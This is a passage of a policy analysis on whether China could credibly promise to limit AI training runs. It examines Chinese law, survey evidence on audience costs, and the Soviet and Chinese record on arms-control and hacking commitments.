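None of these measures limits how powerful an AI system may be. The generative AI measures mainly control content. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and to block material that undermines the state (Wang 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*). Public chatbots and the models behind them must pass an official review, which MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* calls a de facto licence. A company that trained a very powerful model and kept it for internal use would not need to pass this review.

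Companies also influenced these rules. The April 2023 draft required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars proposed softer wording and large companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The final version adopted many of their suggestions, because the government feared falling behind after the release of ChatGPT.

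The Cybersecurity Law ranks above the measures because the Standing Committee passed it, while ministries issued the measures. The amendment added an article that supports AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. It also raised penalties, with a maximum fine of 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. That is less than one percent of the cost of a $200 million training run, so the government would have to rely on its other powers to deter a large company.

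A general AI law could fill the gap, but progress has been slow. NPC delegates proposed one in June 2025 that would classify AI systems by risk and set legal duties at each stage of development, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised only to step up research on AI legislation. In April, a spokesperson previewing the committee's plan for the year did not name an AI law among the bills for deliberation, although the preview left out the backup projects.

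The draft export controls would be the most direct restriction on AI technology itself. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The catalogue is still a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that a requirement to register some transfers in advance took effect the day the catalogue was published. These rules would stop companies from sending military AI abroad, but they would not restrict what the army does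 with it.

### Binding companies and binding rulers

A promise of AI restraint can fail because a company ignores its government or because the government cheats. Chinese law protects much better against a disobedient company than against a cheating government.

Part of China's advantage over companies is speed. Regulators opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it $2.8 billion the following April, and the company accepted the penalty. In October 2020, the American government sued Google for monopolizing internet search, but a judge did not rule on whether Google had broken the law until August 2024. Chinese authorities also opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and state entities have taken board seats at some technology firms. An American president who tried this without legal authority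 would soon be sued.

But the Chinese government's power to restrain companies does not commit it to using that power, because a rival company or a citizens' group could not force officials to enforce the law. The courts are too weak to stop the government from acting quickly against a company, or to make it act at all.

Suppose, using invented figures, that over ten years there is a 5 percent chance that a Chinese company breaks the limit against its government's wishes, and a 30 percent chance that the Chinese government breaks it deliberately. For the United States, suppose the figures are 20 and 15 percent. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of a breach is about 34 percent for China and 32 percent for the United States. The two promises would be almost equally reliable, but inspectors should concentrate on government and military sites in China, while in the United States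 they should watch private companies at least as closely as those sites.

### A legal ceiling on training runs

Suppose both countries pass a law forbidding any training run above a fixed amount of computing, and somebody starts a forbidden run that will take four months.

| Who starts the run | Who could stop it in China | Who could stop it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | The ministry or agency in charge, with the police and the party behind it | A federal agency, usually with a court order |
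| State laboratory | The body that owns it, or party inspectors, unless the leadership approved the run | The department that owns it, inspectors general, Congress, and outside plaintiffs if the law lets them sue |
| Military | The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs | The president and the Defense Department, Congress through its control of funding, and occasionally a court |

In China, officials who learned about a private company's run could end it within days. They could cut off its electricity or cloud computing, suspend its services and question its managers. The company could appeal, but probably not in time to finish the run. The main danger is that local officials might help hide the project.

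An American agency could also act quickly if a judge granted an emergency order. But the company could argue that the agency had misread the law or that the law was unconstitutional, and a judge might suspend the rule while the case continued. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A company with good lawyers might therefore keep its computers running for the whole four months.

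A state laboratory would be harder to stop in both countries. In China, one ministry cannot give binding orders to another of the same rank, so a regulator that discovered a run at another ministry's institute would have to appeal to the cabinet or the party. If the leadership had approved the run, the regulator could do nothing. The constitution lets the Standing Committee set up an investigation entitled to data from every state body, but the committee has apparently never used this power at the national level.

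American agencies do not usually sue one another either, but Congress can let outsiders sue them. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the federal Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant. Congress responded that year by allowing states to fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste rules. Congress could give states or private groups a similar right to act against a federal AI laboratory, although the government might keep them from learning about the project by classifying it.

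In China, only the army's own command could enforce the law against the army. The constitution requires the cabinet to report to the National People's Congress and answer its members' questions. It places neither duty on the Central Military Commission, although the commission's chairman is formally responsible to the Congress. Xi is that chairman, so if he ordered a training run above the ceiling, he would have to enforce the ceiling against himself.

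American law is also weakest against secret military projects. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants that a 1978 statute required. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. Nobody went to prison for running it, and in 2008 Congress legalized much of this kind of surveillance. With a similar delay, a four-month AI training run could end long before anyone exposed it. But Bush eventually had to defend the programme in public and seek a change in the law, and a Chinese leader probably wouldn't have to do either. The American advantage therefore lies mostly in the higher chance that someone will reveal a secret project.

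### Evidence that the law binds its makers

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike. In June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them the same day. China has no comparable case in which a legal body refused something a leader publicly wanted and he gave way.

The closest cases to law binding the party involve institutions below its leadership. In 2016 and 2017 divorced people sent the legislature's Standing Committee almost 1,000 complaints about a Supreme People's Court rule that made them liable for debts their former spouses had run up without their knowledge. The court replaced the rule in 2018 under pressure from the public and the committee's staff. This is evidence that the law can correct a national institution, although the leadership had no obvious stake in the old rule.

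Prosecutions of generals and ministers are much weaker evidence that the law binds the party. They show that the law can be used against very senior people once Xi has turned against them. Heavy fines on technology companies are no better, because they only confirm the state's power over business.

The evidence would be stronger if the Standing Committee annulled a cabinet regulation that the leadership wanted to keep, or if a court upheld a citizen's complaint against a party organization. It would also be stronger if the committee refused to abrogate a treaty, or delayed its decision until the leadership dropped the idea.

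For AI, the earliest sign that the party was binding itself would be the wording of a future law. If the law named the army and state laboratories, and gave a body outside the military the right to inspect their computers, the leadership would have accepted a restriction that no current AI rule places on it. Even then, other governments should wait to see the law enforced before relying on it. The most convincing case would be a published finding that a military laboratory had exceeded the limit, followed by the end of a project that Xi was known to support.

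## Would the public or foreign governments make China pay for a broken promise?

Xi's colleagues and the courts are unlikely to punish him for breaking a promise to another country. Chinese citizens might still turn against the government, and foreigners might refuse to trust China again. Political scientists have tested both possibilities with survey experiments, but most of the experiments were about military crises, not limits on a technology.

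### How Chinese citizens react to an empty threat

The most direct evidence comes from *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (Li and Chen, 2021), which surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. The first two waves, with 3,261 people, copied Tomz's American experiment. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. Some then read that China stayed out, and the rest read that China threatened the invader, moved troops or fought briefly, and then backed down.

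The verbal threat alone raised disapproval by 5.6 percentage points in the first wave, 14 in the second and 12 in the two combined. The first figure could be due to chance, because only about 200 people read each version in that wave, and groups of that size are only large enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 13 points or more.

The table compares the combined Chinese results with Tomz's American ones.

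| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, China | Rise in disapproval, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 points | 16 points |
| Displayed force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force, without casualties | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force, with casualties | 13 points | 32 points |

The penalty grew as the crisis escalated in the United States, but not in China. Li and Chen suggest that Chinese respondents gave their government some credit for showing strength, even when it later backed down. However, the differences among the Chinese figures are small, and some may be due to chance.

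The Chinese government also kept most of its supporters. Most of the new critics after the empty verbal threat would otherwise have been neutral, so the share of respondents who approved fell by only 4.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. In the American experiment, approval fell by 12 points.

The respondents came from an online panel and were younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. Fear doesn't seem to have kept them from criticizing the government, since about 41 percent disapproved of what it did in the story. But people may be more careful now than they were early in Xi's rule.

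### A broken promise to send peacekeepers

The third wave, in May 2015, tested a promise instead of a threat. In the story, a war had caused a humanitarian crisis and the United Nations had voted to send peacekeepers. Each of the 2,114 respondents read one of four versions, and the mission failed in all of them.

| What China did | Change in disapproval compared with staying out |
|---|---|
| Promised peacekeepers and sent them | Almost none |
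| Promised peacekeepers and sent none | +7.3 points |
| Sent peacekeepers and withdrew them midway | +10 points |

Taken together, the two broken promises raised disapproval by 8.7 points. When Li and Chen asked the critics for their reasons, 62 percent of those who gave a usable answer mentioned damage to China's reputation. Of all respondents who gave their views on national reputation, 78 percent said it was very important and that countries must honour their commitments. People may say this readily just after reading about a broken promise. Another 17 percent thought it depended on the situation, and 5 percent put national interests first. One of them remarked that the United States had broken its word and was still powerful.

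This is good evidence that many Chinese citizens care whether their government keeps its promises as well as its threats. But a government that breaks a promise to send peacekeepers does less than it said it would, as it does when it abandons a threat. The experiment doesn't show how citizens would react if their government did more than it said it would, as it would by breaking a limit on AI.

### What unhappy citizens would do

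Disapproval matters to a government only if people act on it. In the first wave, Li and Chen gave critics a short list of possible responses, and about three quarters said they would post or forward comments online. In the third wave, people answered in their own words, and the results were weaker.

| What people would do if unhappy with foreign policy | All respondents | Those who disapproved in the peacekeeping story |
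|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 percent | 36 percent |
| Said they had no complaint or trusted the state | 15 percent | 7 percent |
| Talk to friends | 14 percent | 17 percent |
| Complain on social media | 17 percent | 23 percent |
| Complain to the government | 11 percent | 14 percent |
| Protest | 2 percent | 4 percent |

Two percent of China's adults would be more than 20 million people, so even a small minority could worry the leadership. But the 2 percent in this survey is only 46 respondents, and far fewer people join a protest than tell a survey they would.

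In the first two waves, backing down raised disapproval by only 6.3 points among party members, compared with 11 points among everyone else. Li and Chen think this casts some doubt on the idea that party insiders hold the leader to his word, although an ordinary member has little in common with a general or a Politburo member. Members with university degrees were also the group most willing to act on their discontent and most likely to complain directly to the government.

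### How the government can limit the damage

A government can avoid much of this disapproval by choosing its words carefully. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that it never carried out. Approval also rose when the government justified present restraint by promising future success, or reminded people of past injustices by foreign powers.

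In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) tested five ways of making a concession acceptable. Their 2015 survey described a conflict between China and Japan in which the Chinese leader backed down. Approval was higher if he threatened economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, pointed to the cost of war for China's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. Backing down in the face of American military threats did not raise approval, and may make the public more hostile.

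These results suggest that China could accept a limit on AI, because its leaders could present it as the choice of a peaceful country that wanted to protect its economy, or as a decision reached through the United Nations. They give less reason to expect that China would keep the limit. If the public thought American pressure had forced China to accept it, few people would mind if the government later ignored it.

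The government could also blame a foreign enemy for the breach. In *The enemy behind the scenes*, Wang and Hsu (2025) examine how Chinese propaganda builds support for Russia's war in Ukraine by invoking an archenemy. If China broke an AI agreement, its government could similarly claim that the United States had cheated first.

### Why the public may welcome a broken promise of restraint

Nationalists see backing down from a threat as weakness, but they may see breaking a promise of restraint as a sign of strength. Public opinion could therefore make China's promises of restraint less believable, even though it makes the country's threats believable.

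Suppose that breaking any public commitment lowers a government's approval by 9 points, roughly what Li and Chen found for peacekeeping. If the government abandons a threat that citizens wanted it to carry out, it might lose another 5 points, for a total of 14. If it breaks an AI limit and the forbidden system puts China ahead of the United States, national pride might raise its approval by 12 points, for a net gain of 3. The 5 and the 12 are invented to illustrate how a public that dislikes broken promises could still reward a government for breaking one.

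In the condition from the first section, this would make D, the penalty at home, negative. In the example of the party-state dominated by one man, foreign governments had to impose a penalty of at least 9.1 to deter a breach, even if they were certain to detect it. If D fell from 1 to −1, the penalty would have to be at least 10.9. The leader would also have a reason to reveal the secret programme himself once it had succeeded.

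This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The closest tests are the American experiments on promises to stay out of a war, which found that breaking such a promise brought a smaller penalty than making an empty threat, or no penalty at all. They don't show that breaking the promise wins support. They also suggest that a democratic public may not punish a broken promise of restraint much more than the Chinese public would. But American voters can remove their government, and they are more likely than Chinese citizens to hear about the breach.

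Several findings suggest that Chinese opinion does not always favour the tougher policy. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* describes experiments in which news of Western military action in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine reduced Chinese support for an outright invasion of Taiwan. This news had little effect on support for milder military pressure, and news of Western economic measures had only a slight effect. Citizens may therefore turn against a breach if they expect it to bring serious military danger, and be much less likely to do so if they expect only sanctions.

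Many people may also have no firm view on a technical limit on training AI systems, and they could judge the government mainly by whether it had kept its word. When Chaudoin told Americans that their leader had broken a trade agreement, only those with no opinion on trade reacted much. But fewer people would be undecided about AI limits if state media spent months telling them that AI would decide the country's future.

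### The comparison with climate agreements

*Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (Beiser-McGrath, 2019) surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. Respondents in both countries cared a great deal about how a climate agreement was designed and how much other countries contributed. But their support for the design of such agreements did not fall when they read that other countries were failing to cut their emissions. If nationalism made people hostile to restraint, one would expect such news to reduce their support.

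This result weakens the argument that the public would press China to leave an agreement at the first sign of foreign cheating. It doesn't show that citizens would punish their own government for cheating, because the experiment varied only what other countries did. People may also keep supporting an agreement's design while wanting their own country to do less.

Climate change is also an easier case than AI, because a country that secretly builds a much stronger AI system might gain the power to dominate its neighbours, which it could not do by burning more coal than it promised. Parallel experiments in China and the United States, summarized on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, found signs of a security dilemma in both publics, where steps that one country takes to protect itself look threatening to the other. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view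 sometimes made matters worse. If an AI agreement began to fail, both publics might therefore be less patient than they were over climate.

### Would citizens hear about a breach?

In surveys, researchers tell respondents that the government broke its word. Outside a survey, Chinese citizens would have to learn this from media that the party controls. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* compares this control to a dam with hundreds of gates, which officials can open or close to direct public anger.

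Two crises on the border with India illustrate the difference. During a 72-day standoff in 2017, the Chinese government issued more than 20 statements and warned that the public was losing patience. After deadly clashes in 2020, it tried to minimise public attention. A training run in a guarded data centre would be much easier to hide than the deaths of soldiers.

The Chinese government sometimes publicizes embarrassments, as it did with the case the Philippines brought against its claims in the South China Sea. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* considers possible reasons authoritarian states do this, such as mobilizing supporters, sending a threat abroad or calming the public.

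Before the July 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, most respondents in a Chinese survey supported international arbitration, according to Good Authority's *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*. About 60 percent expected China to win at least a partial victory, and only 20 percent expected a partial or total loss. Respondents to a 2013 survey were on average more than 91 percent confident in China's claims, according to Asia Society's *Surveys Found Majority of Chinese Actually Supported South China Sea Arbitration*. Public support for arbitration probably depended in part on the expectation that China would win.

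State media repeatedly told the public that the tribunal had no authority, and when it ruled for the Philippines, nationalist anger followed. People who had supported arbitration in principle did not visibly punish their government for rejecting the result. A government that had broken an AI agreement could prepare the public in the same way, by attacking the inspectors before they published their findings.

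Foreign governments might try to appeal directly to Chinese citizens. *Does shaming make non-compliance with international court rulings costlier?* (2025) examines whether public criticism reduces Chinese citizens' support for a government that defies an international court. Earlier research suggested that such criticism can lower support for breaking international law. In American experiments on the Paris climate agreement, for example, foreign criticism increased support for compliance, although a government that had partly complied could weaken the effect by responding to the criticism.

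Criticism from a rival may not turn the Chinese public against its government. When researchers showed Chinese citizens American criticism of their country's COVID-19 policies, those who had wanted to read it did not change their minds, while those who would have preferred to avoid it became more supportive of their government. The government could also deny an accusation of secret AI training more easily than it could deny defying a published court ruling.

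### What outsiders read into Chinese opinion

Even a public that cannot remove its leader may help him convince foreigners that he is serious. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that anti-foreign protests can do this, because they may turn against an authoritarian government and are hard to suppress. A government that allows them shows that a concession would be risky, while one that stops them can show that it wants to settle the dispute. China allowed large protests after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001.

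An authoritarian government can signal restraint by suppressing nationalist protests, which is politically risky. If China suppressed protests against an AI agreement, other governments would have some reason to think its leaders wanted the agreement. They would learn much less about whether the leaders would still want it five years later.

Andrew Chubb's surveys suggest that outsiders often misread such signals. The 2022 survey in the Asia Society report collected 10,852 responses in 11 countries around China. People read about a secret confrontation between their country and China, then learned that Beijing had made it public, with an official threat, online anger or street protests. Afterwards, 43 percent thought China was more determined, but 39 percent thought it was less so. Vietnamese respondents tended to treat online anger as a bluff. Responses from Australia, New Zealand and South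 Korea suggested that many people there saw street protests as a way for citizens to vent their frustration.

Experts took Chinese public opinion more seriously. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) surveyed 799 international affairs specialists in nine countries, including the United States. They thought China was more likely to use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down once the Chinese public became involved. But like the ordinary citizens in the earlier survey, they were more likely to favour a tougher response than a compromise.

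Feelings about China also affect these judgements. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 13,051 people in 11 countries in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*. People who disliked China tended to think it more likely to carry out its threats, and this link was about as strong as the link with beliefs about China's military and economic power. Dislike of China would probably also make people less willing to believe its promises of restraint, but the survey did not ask about such promises.

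Outsiders may also assume that a dictator faces domestic constraints when he doesn't. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about an unnamed country that threatened to remove an American military base from a neighbouring state and then did nothing. The empty threat lowered respondents' estimates of the leader's approval at home by 27 points if he led a democracy and 30 points if he was a dictator, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents weren't told whether the dictator's colleagues or citizens could punish him. If American officials made the same assumption about a promise from Xi, they could overestimate how much a breach would hurt him at home.

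### The price abroad

Foreigners have a stronger reason than Chinese citizens to object to a broken promise of restraint, because the breach threatens them. In May 2024, researchers gave 1,515 American adults a story in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

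| Effect of learning about the earlier commitment | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4 | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Share likely to believe future commitments | −18 points | −5 points, possibly due to chance |

Everyone who read about a given country read about the same buildup, so these figures measure the effect of the broken promise alone. The broken promise hurt China's reputation among Americans more than Japan's, which fits the idea that people forgive an ally more easily than a rival.

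Trust in both governments fell after respondents learned about the commitment, but any drop in respondents' willingness to work with either government was too small to rule out chance. Trust in the two countries' citizens did not clearly change either. The American public might therefore doubt the next Chinese promise and still support further negotiations.

The reputational penalty would be a weak deterrent if the breach had already given China a decisive lead, because China would then have less need for others to believe its promises. It would matter more if China still wanted agreements on trade, climate or other weapons. It also depends on Americans learning about the breach and on their government acting on what they think. The record of earlier agreements is a better guide to what governments do.

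China could also try to resist the pressure by openly rejecting foreign criticism. *Does defiance work?* (2026) finds that this can reduce further pressure to comply, though the effect depends on the government's relationship with the foreign public. But the research concerns criticism of Japan and China over human rights, an issue on which outsiders can express disapproval without feeling directly threatened. If China broke a promise on AI, they might feel threatened and be much less willing to stop pressing for compliance.

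### An experiment on AI restraint

A new experiment could test directly whether Chinese citizens would punish a breach. Researchers would describe an AI system that could speed up weapons research, then give each respondent one of five versions of what happened next.

| Version | Earlier promise | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Does not train the system |
| 2 | Not to train the system | Keeps its promise |
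| 3 | None | Trains the system |
| 4 | Not to train the system | Trains it anyway |
| 5 | Not to train the system | Trains it anyway and says the United States cheated first |

Versions 3 and 4 describe the same action, but only version 4 includes a promise, so the difference in disapproval between them is the usual measure of an audience cost. If disapproval were 7 to 10 points higher in version 4, Chinese citizens would be treating AI restraint much like peacekeeping, and the fear that nationalism cancels the penalty for a broken promise would be wrong.

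A leader who has already made the promise faces a different choice, between keeping it (version 2) and breaking it (version 4). If more Chinese respondents approved of version 4 than version 2, their leader could gain popularity by breaking his word, even if they disliked the inconsistency.

Each version would need about 960 readers per country to reliably detect a rise in disapproval from 30 to 36 percent, for a total of 4,800 people in both China and the United States. Some Chinese respondents might hide their disapproval, so the researchers should also ask indirectly. They could show everyone the same list of statements, add a criticism of the government for a randomly chosen half, and ask only how many statements each person agreed with. The difference between the two groups' average counts would show what share of people agreed with the criticism, without revealing any individual's view.

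The American half of the experiment would show whether a democratic public is better at enforcing this kind of promise. If both publics penalized a broken promise similarly, the democratic advantage would have to come from elections, the press and the courts rather than public attitudes.

Version 5 would be the most useful to negotiators. If a false accusation removed the penalty in either country, an agreement would need a quick way to disprove such accusations, for instance by letting each side's inspectors visit the other's data centres and publish what they found.

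## How party-states have kept earlier promises of restraint

In 1972 the Soviet Union promised to give up biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1987 it promised to destroy its medium-range missiles, and did so. The Communist Party ruled both times, so party rule alone cannot explain the difference. China's record is harder to judge, because two of its best-known promises were vague and governments still disagree about whether it kept them.

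For each promise, it helps to ask what the government promised, what it could gain by cheating, who at home could have objected, who could have caught the cheating, and what happened.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

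President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969. Many Soviet officials believed he was lying, in which case cheating would keep the Soviet Union from falling behind. But they saw a reason to keep cheating even if he meant it, because the Soviet Union would then have a weapon that its main rival had given up.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Together with the army's laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people at its height and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

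Leonid Brezhnev led the country at the time. His colleagues had removed his predecessor, Khrushchev, and could probably have removed Brezhnev too. Weeks expects elites to restrain the leader in this kind of regime, yet no senior official is known to have tried to stop the programme. The generals and arms industry officials who knew most about it wanted it, and they told Soviet diplomats very little about it.

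Outsiders had clues about the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. From 1984 the American government formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but it had no detailed account from inside the programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

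In the earlier whistleblower example, each person who knew about a breach had at least a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it. If 30,000 people worked on the Soviet programme for 15 years and only Pasechnik gave the West a full account, each person's chance of doing so in a given year was about 1 in 450,000. The figure is crude, since many employees didn't know what their work was for and few could travel. But it suggests that a closed state can hide a very large project for much longer than the earlier example implied.

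The United States and Britain confronted Gorbachev about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1990. They did so privately, partly to avoid weakening him, so the Soviet Union faced almost no public consequences. Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

### The INF Treaty

The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

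The Soviet Union could have gained only a little by hiding a few dozen missiles, because its long-range missiles could already reach the same targets. Generals were the people at home most likely to object, and they objected to the promise itself. They particularly resented losing the SS-23, a new missile whose range they put at 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover. Pressure from the Soviet elite therefore made the promise harder to keep.

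Inspectors from each side counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and could return at short notice. They also lived outside one missile factory in each country. However, in 1990 Western governments learned that the Soviet Union had given some SS-23s to its East European allies before it signed the treaty. Still, the inspections gave the United States good evidence that the Soviet Union had eliminated the missiles it had declared.

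The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and the tests had probably begun several years earlier. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, DiNanno (2026) gives the American view that Russian violations had put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, and adds that new American missiles of this range are close to deployment.

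So the serious breach came after the inspectors had left. But by then Vladimir Putin dominated the Russian government, and Russia had begun to complain that the treaty left countries such as China free to build the same missiles. Any of these changes could explain the breach.

### The 2015 promise on hacking

In September 2015 Xi made two promises of restraint at a news conference with President Barack Obama in Washington. In one, according to the text China Daily (2015) published, each government agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking that steals business secrets to help its companies compete. Spying for military or political purposes remained allowed.

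Stolen designs could save a Chinese company years of research, so the gain from cheating was large. Nobody in the party had an obvious reason to defend foreign companies. But Xi had his own reason to rein in the hackers, because some officials and officers were using state resources for their own ends.

Xi was also under pressure from abroad. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Shortly before Xi's visit, news leaked that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions, and China quickly sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior party security official, to work out a deal, as PBS reported. Obama said at the news conference that the question was whether actions would follow the words (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

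Outsiders could check this promise fairly well because the hackers broke into computers outside China. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, covers 72 groups that appeared to operate from China or support its interests. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at organizations in the United States.

The monthly number of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers said in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that China appeared to be keeping its word.

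But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributes it to Xi's reorganization of the army, public exposure of the hackers and pressure from the American government. The pledge cannot have caused the earlier part of the decline, but it may have helped to keep the numbers low, since Lawfare, an American website on law and security, puts them below ten a month from the autumn of 2015. FireEye could also see only some networks, and hackers who had become more careful would have left fewer traces.

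Even a visible break-in did not prove that China broke the promise. Thirteen groups continued to attack companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise was made. Some were interested in navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. A security company could see hackers collecting the files, but not whether the files later went to an army laboratory or a Chinese manufacturer. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) points out that this ambiguity created a grey zone.

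The restraint may not have lasted. Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* describes the downturn, followed by evidence that Beijing had changed its methods. In December 2018 the United States charged two alleged members of APT10, a group it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries.

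US Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 promise (US Justice Department, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise to London (The Jakarta Post, *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries*, 2018). China denied the charges. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) still considered both countries' adherence critical to the wider norm against commercial hacking.

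The case suggests that the threat of foreign punishment can restrain China even when nobody at home is likely to object. It may also show that this restraint weakens when the threat becomes less effective. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over the theft of technology, so China had less reason to expect that restraint would spare it from punishment.

### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

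Xi's other promise concerned the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea that China calls the Nansha Islands. Several of China's neighbours claim some or all of them. Xi said China's construction there did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization".

Xi's statement surprised many American officials, who immediately tried to build on it, although its meaning was unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi had described an intention without defining militarization or naming any weapon that China would keep off the islands. A year earlier, China had rejected an American and Philippine proposal to freeze island building. If China had wanted to limit itself clearly, it could have negotiated from that proposal.

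China had already created about 13 square kilometres of land on seven reefs. Over the next three years it completed three-kilometre runways on three of them, with radar and hangars for dozens of fighter aircraft. By late 2016 satellite images showed what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns on all seven. In 2018 American officials reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest outposts.

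China argues that this did not break the promise. In December 2016 its defence ministry said most of the construction was for civilian use and any military facilities were for self-defence. The ministry compared these facilities to a slingshot that a householder readies when someone swaggers at his door. Chinese officials also said American naval patrols were militarizing the area.

This reading has some basis in what Xi said, because he had just claimed the islands as Chinese territory and asserted China's right to uphold its sovereignty. But few outsiders would have understood his words to allow anti-ship missiles that can threaten vessels hundreds of kilometres away. At most, China kept a much narrower promise than the one its listeners thought they heard.

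The gain was lasting military control over a disputed sea, and the Chinese officers who might have had a say got new bases. Detection was almost certain, since anyone could buy satellite images of the islands, so p_f in the condition from the first section was close to 1. But the penalty, F, was far too low. The United States withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise in 2018 and restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies in 2020.

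### The halt to nuclear tests

China announced on 29 July 1996 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons the next day, and it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) that September. *Holding the line* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, presents 30 years of continuous observance as a mark of China's reliability. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion, however small. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it has not entered into force.

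China had carried out 45 nuclear tests by 1996. A few small tests now could still be useful, because China is rapidly expanding its arsenal and may want new types of warhead. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarizes a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that secret tests below 100 tons of TNT equivalent could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help to check improved designs.

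Chinese diplomats, who have defended the halt for decades, would have a reason to object to a secret test. But they have no authority over the army, so they might not know about a test and could not stop one.

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden the tests by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the CTBT.

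American officials later said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded the event, and they estimated its magnitude at 2.75, according to the research centre VCDNP (2026).

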